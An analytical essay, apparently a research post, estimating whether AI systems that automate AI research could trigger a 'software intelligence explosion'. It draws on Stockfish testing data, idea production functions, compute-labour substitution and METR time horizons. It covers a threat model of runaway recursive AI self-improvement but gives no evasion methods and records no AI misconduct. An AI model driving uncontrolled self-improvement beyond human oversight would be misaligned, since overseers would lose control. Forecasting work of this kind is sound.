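Comparing two versions of Stockfish on equal hardware does not show how much hardware its developers used to get from one to the other. They submit each proposed change to Fishtest, a system that uses volunteers' computers to play the changed engine against the current one until the difference is statistically clear. Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* lists 1,130 volunteers lending computers and 162 developers in June 2018, and 2,226 volunteers and 363 developers in July 2024. By version 16, released in 2023, the project had access to tens of thousands of processor cores. It describes the reliable supply of testing resources as "key for the progress of the engine".

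Erdil and colleagues capture much of this growth because their input is the number of tests, but tests differ greatly in size. In May 2025 one small change, worth about 1.2 Elo, needed 177,720 long games to pass, according to the change log in *Stockfish*, a thread on the Open Chess forum. On another forum, Ajedrecista and Michel worked out in *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference* that halving the margin a test has to resolve requires roughly four times as many games. If improvements get smaller as the engine gets better, each test uses more computing, and a count of tests understates the growth of research input. If computing per test had risen by 10% a year, for example, input would have grown by about 33% a year, and the simple ratio would be 1.7 instead of 2.4. The fitted r would probably fall as well.

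The size of this correction is hard to estimate. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes statistical methods that save a substantial number of games, which would offset some of the growth. But since 2020 the engine has also depended on training neural networks, which a count of tests doesn't include. For version 18, Stockfish reports a training system that can handle over 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, a separate chess engine. The computing used for those evaluations is also an input to Stockfish's research.

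### What chess can say about other software

Taken at face value, 0.825 is below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress on fixed compute, though the standard error allows values above it. Because the estimate is close to 1, progress would slow only gently if AI systems did the research on fixed compute and the exponents were those fitted to Stockfish. After ten doublings of efficiency, a thousandfold improvement, progress would still run at more than half its original pace.

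Stockfish has no such feedback loop. Its test games are timed, so a more efficient engine plays better moves in the same time but doesn't free computers for more tests unless the developers shorten the games. The estimate is useful only as a guide to how quickly ideas for improving software run out. Even for that, chess is a special case, because developers can have a program play itself hundreds of thousands of times and tell from the score whether a change helped, while most software has no test as easy and decisive.

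Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the chess estimate the most weight because it has the best data, and treats it as weak evidence against acceleration in software alone. The higher estimate for image recognition is hard to use as counterevidence because it concerns the compute needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the compute needed to run a trained model.

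The larger difficulty, as with chips, is that the chess estimate describes the return when researchers and their equipment grow together. It is probably too optimistic for a laboratory that multiplied its AI researchers but not its computers, because the laboratory would have many more ideas to test but no more machines to test them on.

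## An AI laboratory whose stock of compute is fixed

AI laboratories make a product that can do research on itself, whereas a stronger version of Stockfish only plays better chess. In a hypothetical laboratory where AI systems do all the research and nobody adds any chips, only the software improves, meaning everything apart from the chips, including training methods, data and the tools that a finished model uses. Each improvement lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

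Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analysed this case and used the term "software intelligence explosion" for the version in which progress accelerates. They held the chips fixed to see whether better algorithms alone could drive the acceleration. No laboratory has reached that point yet. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

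### The size of the workforce

Full automation would probably begin with a jump in the amount of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, so the same chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. It also assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's models, which might be badly wrong at first. Eth and Davidson point out that early systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

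Eth and Davidson's rough guess is that software efficiency would double every month or two just after automation, compared with every six months before. What happens after that depends on r.

### Doublings that take longer or shorter

A toy model illustrates the role of r. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the laboratory starts with a single researcher. The first two papers double the laboratory's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Later doublings need more papers because the easy ideas have already been found.

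| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the second, each takes 25% less time, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. If the number of papers exactly doubles, each doubling takes as long as the last, because the workforce doubles too. The number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research, r, is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

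Even a slowdown can bring a lot of progress. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later one takes 35% longer than the one before, yet software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, and all of them together would take less than three months. (Both examples assume that λ is 1.)

### Eth and Davidson's range for r

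Eth and Davidson began by collecting estimates of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. In image recognition, the compute needed to run a program of a given accuracy halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017. The compute needed to train a program halved every 4 to 6 months in language translation, every 4 months in the game of Go and every 25 days in the video game Dota, although these records are short and rough. For large language models, training compute halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), and the price of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months. The 8-month figure probably understates the pace of progress because it leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the 3.6-month figure probably overstates it because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or profit margins shrink. Eth and Davidson chose a value between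 the two, six months, for both training and running.

To calculate r from this speed, they also needed the growth rate of research effort. They mostly relied on Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r, which range from 0.8 to 3.5 for chess, image recognition and solvers, and on an estimate of 1.6 for how efficiently programs that learn by trial and error use their training data. They added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. On large problems, the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. They advise particular caution about this figure, and most programmers do no research on algorithms.

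They then made three adjustments. First, better prompting and faster ways of running a model multiply the gains from better training. If these methods improve as fast as training does, and the effort behind them grows at the same rate, software doubles twice as often for the same growth in effort, so r could be up to twice as high. Second, counting new abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might double r again. This gave a range of about 1 to 4. Third, they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of compute, because compute for experiments grew rapidly in the years the estimates cover.

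All three adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range extends well to either side of the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson consider an explosion "at least decently likely" but say that nobody can be confident either way. They also expect r to fall eventually, because what a given set of chips can do must have some limit.

### Why Ho and Whitfill distrust their own estimates

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They measured research effort by counting published papers and used the same statistical method as Erdil and colleagues. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. Together, the 90% ranges run from 0.4 to 3.2, and only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

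The second method uses OpenAI's own growth between 2022 and 2025. Its staff grew by 85% a year, continuously compounded, and its spending on compute by 130%. Compute made up about two-thirds of its research spending, so total research input grew by about 115%. Software efficiency in language models grew by about 110%, which is a threefold gain each year. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research input gives an r of 0.96, about half the estimate for language models from counting papers.

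These estimates apply when researchers and compute grow together. For the case where compute for experiments is fixed, Ho and Whitfill multiply r by labour's share of research input, about a third, which puts all of their estimates below 1. Multiplying Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 by the same share would give about 0.3 to 1.3.

Ho and Whitfill think all of this rests on weak data. A count of papers about language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature inspired by work on image recognition. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true r may be higher. They had only one average growth rate of progress for each field and had to assume it was steady. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

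Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the idea production function still holds in such extreme conditions. Economists designed it for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas the research workforce in an automated laboratory might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, but in reality they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill therefore recommend direct tests, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they innovate.

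Chan and colleagues used the estimates from paper counts to calculate how quickly progress would speed up if r stayed the same and no other bottleneck appeared. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. But they used the average exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. With the same r, the tenfold speedup would take almost two years if λ were 1, and more than three and a half years if λ were 0.5.

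### How fast do algorithms improve?

Much of the disagreement about r comes from differing estimates of how fast past progress was. A review in Epoch AI's newsletter lists estimates of how much less compute it takes each year to train a language model of a given ability. The central estimates range from a threefold to a twentyfold saving, and the uncertainty around them extends from 1.5-fold to 400-fold. The reviewer's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

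The next table shows how much this matters, using Ho and Whitfill's figures for the growth of research input at OpenAI.

| Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The value of r depends on the number of doublings, and a tenfold gain contains only 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold one. Changing the gain from threefold to tenfold therefore raises r by less than the several-fold increase that Epoch AI's reviewer expects, but it still takes r from just under 1 to 2 in the last column.

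The estimates vary so much partly because laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use. Some analysts pick a level of ability and fit a trend line to the few AI models known to have reached it, which can give badly wrong results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold. Other analysts fit a statistical model to many systems at once, but one such model was based on the assumption that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Correcting this might lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

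Tenfold a year also seems high given how little the designs have changed. At that rate, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would have to be about a million times as efficient, although the two systems are built in fairly similar ways. Better data probably explains part of the gain, and some of that data comes from larger models. DistilBERT, for example, was trained to imitate a larger model and kept 97% of its ability with 3% of the training compute, but that comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Other gains may appear only in very large training runs, and a laboratory with fixed compute could not rely on getting more of those gains.

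### Tadepalli's two conditions

These figures all cover training models, not running them. They also rest on the assumption that enough weak AI researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

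Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do a fraction f of them (the automation share), and only people can do the rest. Better technology has two effects. It expands what AI can do, so the human-only share, 1 − f, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). It also increases the output of each unit of compute on the automated tasks, in proportion to A^η. Tadepalli calls the first effect capability and the second efficiency. Because the tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, each effect is subject to a ceiling on research output, R:

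R ≤ L / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

R ≤ L + X

L is the number of human researchers, and X is the work of the AI systems, measured in the number of researchers it would replace.

The first ceiling applies even if AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth and do ten times as much of each remaining task. If σ is 0, research needs every task in a fixed proportion, so it can rise at most tenfold. With Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold, because abundant work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce work on the others.

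The second ceiling applies even if AI can do almost everything. A fixed set of chips can do only a fixed amount of work unless efficiency improves, so automating more tasks leaves less of that work for each one.

As A grows, the first ceiling rises in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)) and the second eventually in proportion to A^η. Putting each into the idea production function gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λμ/(1−σ) − β) in the first case and A^(λη − β) in the second. Progress keeps accelerating only if both exponents are positive, which means that two ratios must exceed 1:

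capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1−σ)β)

efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β

The lower of the two governs long-run growth. r_E is the familiar r, applied to running AI systems instead of training them.

**Efficiency.** Tadepalli estimates r_E by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. The efficiency figure is a weighted average. Half the weight goes to an estimate from the prices of openly available models. After an adjustment for cheaper hardware, this estimate has the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science falling by a factor of 3.2 a year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half. The average is 92% a year, continuously compounded, while staff at leading laboratories grew by 86%, which gives an r_E of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. This estimate is close to the central value of 1.2 (range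 0.4 to 3.6) that Tadepalli lists for Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an earlier simulation of a laboratory with fixed compute.

The average combines very different estimates. One of the training estimates is 9% a year, because it includes only improvements that help equally at every scale. Using that estimate alone would give an r_E of 0.1, while using the price estimate alone would give 1.4. The data also cover different periods, as the staff figures start in late 2022 and the training estimates go back to 2012.

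An r_E of 1.07 would produce barely noticeable acceleration. Even if λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency would eventually raise the pace of progress by less than 5%, so making progress ten times as fast would take about 50 doublings.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon and none that is longer, and uses 96 METR tasks with measured human completion times to estimate how much work the longer tasks contain. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining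 human work. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, and arrives at an r_C of 3.45.

This looks well above 1, but the evidence is limited. Only 15 of the 96 tasks take longer than four hours, and the 60% comes from those 15. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour lowers it to 30% and r_C to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead has almost the same effect, and doing both lowers r_C to about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring.

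Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with the inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values. The median r_C is 2.01, well below the 3.45 from the main values, because the ranges for σ and for the distribution of task lengths extend further below the main values than above them. The 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22. Progress accelerates in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency alone improves too slowly for acceleration in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

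Efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty about whether progress accelerates. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

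The model leaves out compute for experiments. If AI becomes better than the best people at choosing research directions, this enters the model only as a gain in efficiency. The model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it describes a laboratory on the way to full automation. Once AI can do every task, the first ceiling disappears and only r_E, the less promising of the two ratios, matters.

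### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

When r is above 1, the equations for a fully automated laboratory make A infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this result depends on the form of the equations and that growth can accelerate for ever without becoming infinite.

Let the rate of progress be any positive function of the level already reached, dA/dt = h(A). A small step dA then takes a time of dA/h(A), and the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

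T = ∫ dA / h(A), integrated from A₀ to infinity

If this integral is finite, A becomes infinite at time T. In the automated laboratory h(A) is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), which makes the integral finite whenever λ is greater than β. Now consider a slightly slower function:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But A is still finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which increases very slowly but without limit. The solution is A = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and 1.1 million after three.

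Ord suggests that such growth could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution increases with the logarithm of their number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that this is a narrow case, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily prevent such growth.

He gives more weight to the generation time, the time one round of improvement takes. The differential equations assume that every gain feeds back into research instantly. A real laboratory has to design, train and test a better model before using it, and training alone can take months. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the gains are. For A to become infinite in finite time, it must grow without limit and the generation times must shrink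 fast enough to have a finite sum. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, have no finite sum.

Eth and Davidson expect training runs to get shorter. If training became 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could use part of the gain to finish in a third of the time and the rest to train a more powerful model. Ord doubts that training times can keep shrinking to zero. In the toy model's accelerating case, suppose each round doubles efficiency but takes at least half a month. The laboratory reaches this minimum after five doublings, or about six months. Efficiency then doubles every half month, and after eight months it is a few hundred times its starting level. Growth has gone from a slow exponential to a fast one. Ord finds this course plausible, with fast growth continuing until it approaches some physical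 or practical ceiling. This could still be dangerously fast, since a constant tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress each year.

So no measurement over a limited period can show whether growth will become infinite. If monthly growth rose from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in the same way, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which accelerates forever but stays finite. An r above 1 in today's data is some evidence that progress would accelerate after full automation. How long the acceleration lasted would depend on how r changed and how short the rounds could become, so Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

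## Research that needs compute for experiments

Researchers usually test a new training method by trying it on a model, which takes computing power. As AI software improved over the past decade, laboratories hired more researchers and also gave them far more compute for experiments. If a laboratory automated its research without adding chips, only the number of researchers would grow. Crediting all past progress to researchers therefore overstates what the added researchers could achieve with the same chips.

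### Splitting the credit between staff and compute

Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI gave an r of 0.96. Dividing the 110% annual growth in software efficiency by the 85% growth in staff alone would have overstated r at 1.29.

Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's budget to estimate how much compute contributes to research. A company that spends its money well buys compute until another dollar of it adds as much research as another dollar of salary, and each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which puts compute's share at 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff but include staff equity and a broader range of research spending. They use the midpoint, 67%.

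On that basis, compute accounts for three-quarters of the 115% annual growth in research input.

| Assumption | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff get all the credit | 110 / 85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute share the credit and grow together | 110 / 115 | 0.96 |
| They share the credit, but only staff grow from now on | 0.33 × 0.96 | 0.32 |

The return falls to 0.32 because 1% more researchers, with the same compute, add only 0.33% to research input. If compute's share is 59% or 75% instead, the return is 0.40 or 0.23. If past efficiency gains were tenfold a year, which is the best guess of Epoch AI's reviewer, the return would still be only 0.66. A return of 1 would require gains of about 33-fold a year, which is far above that guess but within the wide range the reviewer allowed for.

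### What wages and chip prices reveal

The 0.32 is right only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, is exactly 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if σ is above 1, a growing AI workforce can eventually make up for the missing compute, so the full r of 0.96 applies. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute limits research effort however many researchers there are. Progress would then accelerate without end only if β were below 0, meaning that each advance made the next one easier. But then a team of human researchers of constant size would be enough to set off the acceleration, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

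They estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories: DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a cost-conscious laboratory uses more compute per employee, and it will shift further if compute can easily do the work of people. In Whitfill and Wu's model this gives

log(compute / staff) = constant + σ · log(wage / price of compute)

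If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using about 20% more compute per employee, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is about 2. Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each laboratory was probably using.

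This regression gives a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest models. Bigger models need bigger experiments, so they added training compute to the regression. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the result is compatible with zero. A σ of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional large experiments.

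The two versions disagree because the price they use falls relative to wages in one and rises in the other. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a larger share of their money on it, as they would if it were a good substitute for staff. But their largest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If laboratories could easily have replaced such experiments with staff, they would have spent a larger share of their money on staff, but they spent a smaller one.

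I would not put much weight on either number. The data contain fewer than thirty yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the second regression can detect only whether staff numbers changed with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%. A different constant ratio would leave σ unchanged, but a ratio that changed over the decade could badly distort the results.

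Whitfill and Wu argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ. This argument is weak here because they calculated research compute from training compute. Their estimate of 2.58 for σ is also sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. Another method lowered it to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could easily be 1.

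### The ceiling on progress

When σ is below 1, we can calculate how much an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress. The standard formula is

Y = [α · K^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute and L is labour, and all three start at 1. The weight α is compute's initial share of research input. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches α^(1/ρ) but never exceeds it. If compute and labour have equal weights, that limit is 2^(−1/ρ).

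| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Ceiling if compute's weight is two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none | none |

Discussions of this ceiling usually assume equal weights, but OpenAI's budget suggests that compute's weight is nearer two-thirds, which would lower the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to about 8.

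A laboratory could not stay at its ceiling for long either, because ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, close to Ho and Whitfill's average, each doubling of software efficiency halves the pace of progress. A laboratory that started at 32 times today's pace would slow to today's pace once its software was 32 times as efficient, unless better software also reduced the compute its experiments needed.

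Researchers at Epoch AI argued that the ceiling is low, based on a figure from another industry. Oberfield and Raval (2014) had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between capital and labour in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. The Epoch AI researchers therefore expected any acceleration from software alone to end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

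### Davidson's replies

Davidson responds to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply a laboratory's labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not workers who are cleverer or think faster. Most of them cover short periods, and over longer periods ρ seems to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days.

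These are good reasons to distrust a ρ of −0.4, but they don't establish a better value. The point about reorganisation is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a factory adapting to plentiful labour can buy different machines, while this laboratory has to keep its existing chips.

His reply about how much compute experiments need would change the calculation most. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Better software then increases labour and experiments in the same proportion, so total research input also rises in that proportion, whatever the value of σ. The relevant return is therefore the full 0.96 rather than 0.32.

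A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter. The number of these a laboratory can run depends on the ratio of its total compute to the compute used in its largest training run, and better software does not change that ratio. Davidson points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving. This is decent evidence against an extreme compute bottleneck, but weaker evidence about individual laboratories, because the leading ones may have expanded their own compute about as fast as their largest runs.

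Davidson also expects plentiful AI labour to get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, test ideas on smaller models, and concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for a finished model. He thinks one of these approaches might be enough. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* suggested similar savings. They still expected experiments to limit progress, and guessed, with great uncertainty, that abundant AI labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

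Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and has doubts about one below 30, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, a ρ of −0.2 makes progress 10 times as fast. That fits the interviews, but a ρ of −1 fits them too. If compute's weight is two-thirds, a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. Davidson says the difference between −0.2 and 0 hardly matters until labour has grown more than a thousandfold, but at a thousandfold, with equal weights, progress is 10 times today's pace if ρ is −0.2 and 32 times if ρ is 0.

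Companies with little compute already have a strong incentive to save on experiments, and they can copy published methods. Yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that firms such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Human researchers, at least, have not found an easy way to avoid these experiments. Overall, Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase a laboratory's effective training compute (its compute multiplied by its software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

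### Advances that pay only at large scale

Growing compute may also have raised past estimates of progress in another way. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some algorithms save a larger fraction of compute the more compute a laboratory uses. They trained small language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Some used the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models, and others used the LSTM, the standard design before it. The researchers also removed later refinements from the transformer to see how much each had contributed.

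Most refinements saved less than half the compute, and their benefit did not depend on scale. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer saved more, and its advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. According to the fitted curves, this advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. At the scale of large training runs in 2023, the switch would reduce the compute needed 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, adds a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can account for, measured in doublings.

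Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. The current version of the paper gives about 2.1 times a year at the frontier, or 3,360-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. That total excludes gains from better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens, which the small-scale total of 76-fold includes. Including them would raise the frontier rate to about 2.4 times a year.

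The frontier figure is extrapolated from models thousands of times smaller than those it describes. If the difference between the two scaling curves were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would be between 485-fold and about 36,000-fold, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. Even the lower rate is above 1.5. The true gap could also be wider. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute and reaches 7-fold or 20-fold.

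This complicates the measurement of r. Suppose nobody invents anything after the mixture-of-experts transformer, but laboratories keep enlarging their training runs. Their software would still appear to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM of the same size. It would show no improvement over an ordinary transformer if the gain from mixture-of-experts is constant, as Gundlach and colleagues assume. An analyst using the LSTM benchmark would credit researchers with progress that came from buying chips.

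As a rough illustration, we can combine these rates with the 115% growth in research input at OpenAI, although the figures cover different years. A gain of 2.5 times a year gives an r of 0.80, and a gain of 1.5 times gives 0.35. With compute for experiments also fixed, these values fall to about 0.26 and 0.12.

These experiments also bear on Davidson's hope that small trials can replace large ones. The transformer's advantage was visible even in tiny models, so a small trial would have found it but greatly understated its value. The rule for dividing compute between model size and training text is a less encouraging case. The earlier rule was wrong partly because it came from experiments on small models, and the error became serious only when laboratories trained much bigger ones.

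Cunningham and colleagues offer a different explanation for the pattern. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute and searched for algorithms that would use it well. They had little reason to perfect methods for the amount of compute they already had. If compute stopped growing, they could focus on getting more from small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. The past rate of progress at small scale would then underestimate what they could achieve by focusing on it.

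That is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the historical record because no leading laboratory has worked for years with a fixed stock of chips. Tillman adds that if a laboratory's compute stopped growing at a very high level, there might still be many algorithms left to discover that work only at that level. Scale-dependent progress is therefore a reason to expect slower progress on fixed compute, but it also makes past rates a less reliable guide.

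### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would give each research team a random amount of both compute and labour, extending Ho and Whitfill's idea of random compute budgets. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed such data as ideal. Because the test would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

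The managers' answers would have to be implausibly precise to show whether the pace of research has a ceiling. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises the pace by 33% if ρ is −1, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 41% if it is 0. A survey can't distinguish 40% from 41%, yet a ρ of −0.2 implies a ceiling of 32 times the original pace, while a ρ of 0 implies no ceiling. With a hundred times the labour, the pace would be 2, 6 or 10 times the original, and researchers could distinguish these results in an experiment. AI labour is probably the only kind that a laboratory could increase a hundredfold for a test.

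Laboratories have begun to make this change for their own reasons. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If OpenAI also published how much faster its research went and what happened to its experiments, outsiders could learn more from that than from a decade of data on wages and chip prices.

The closest thing to a direct test in 2026 was METR (2026), which compared the returns to spending on AI agents and on people. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost less than that, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars,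 so people did better with large budgets.

This suggests that more spending on today's agents soon stops helping, at least on a problem where others have already found many of the improvements. But the agents' curve comes from a single run, and METR did not test people and agents working together. The agents' costs also combined compute for thinking with compute for experiments, and METR would have to vary the two separately to estimate σ.

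## AI companies whose compute grows every year

The computing power, staff and budgets of leading AI companies all grow every year. Some of that growth results from the companies' own progress, because better models attract customers and investors whose money buys more compute. An r below 1 would make progress slow down on fixed compute, but it could still be high enough to prevent a slowdown at a company that keeps buying chips.

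### How fast the inputs grow

The world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. A dollar buys about 49% more compute each year, so spending on chips must be growing about 2.2-fold a year. Staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. If the laboratories' compute kept pace with the world's, compute per employee rose 10% to 65% a year.

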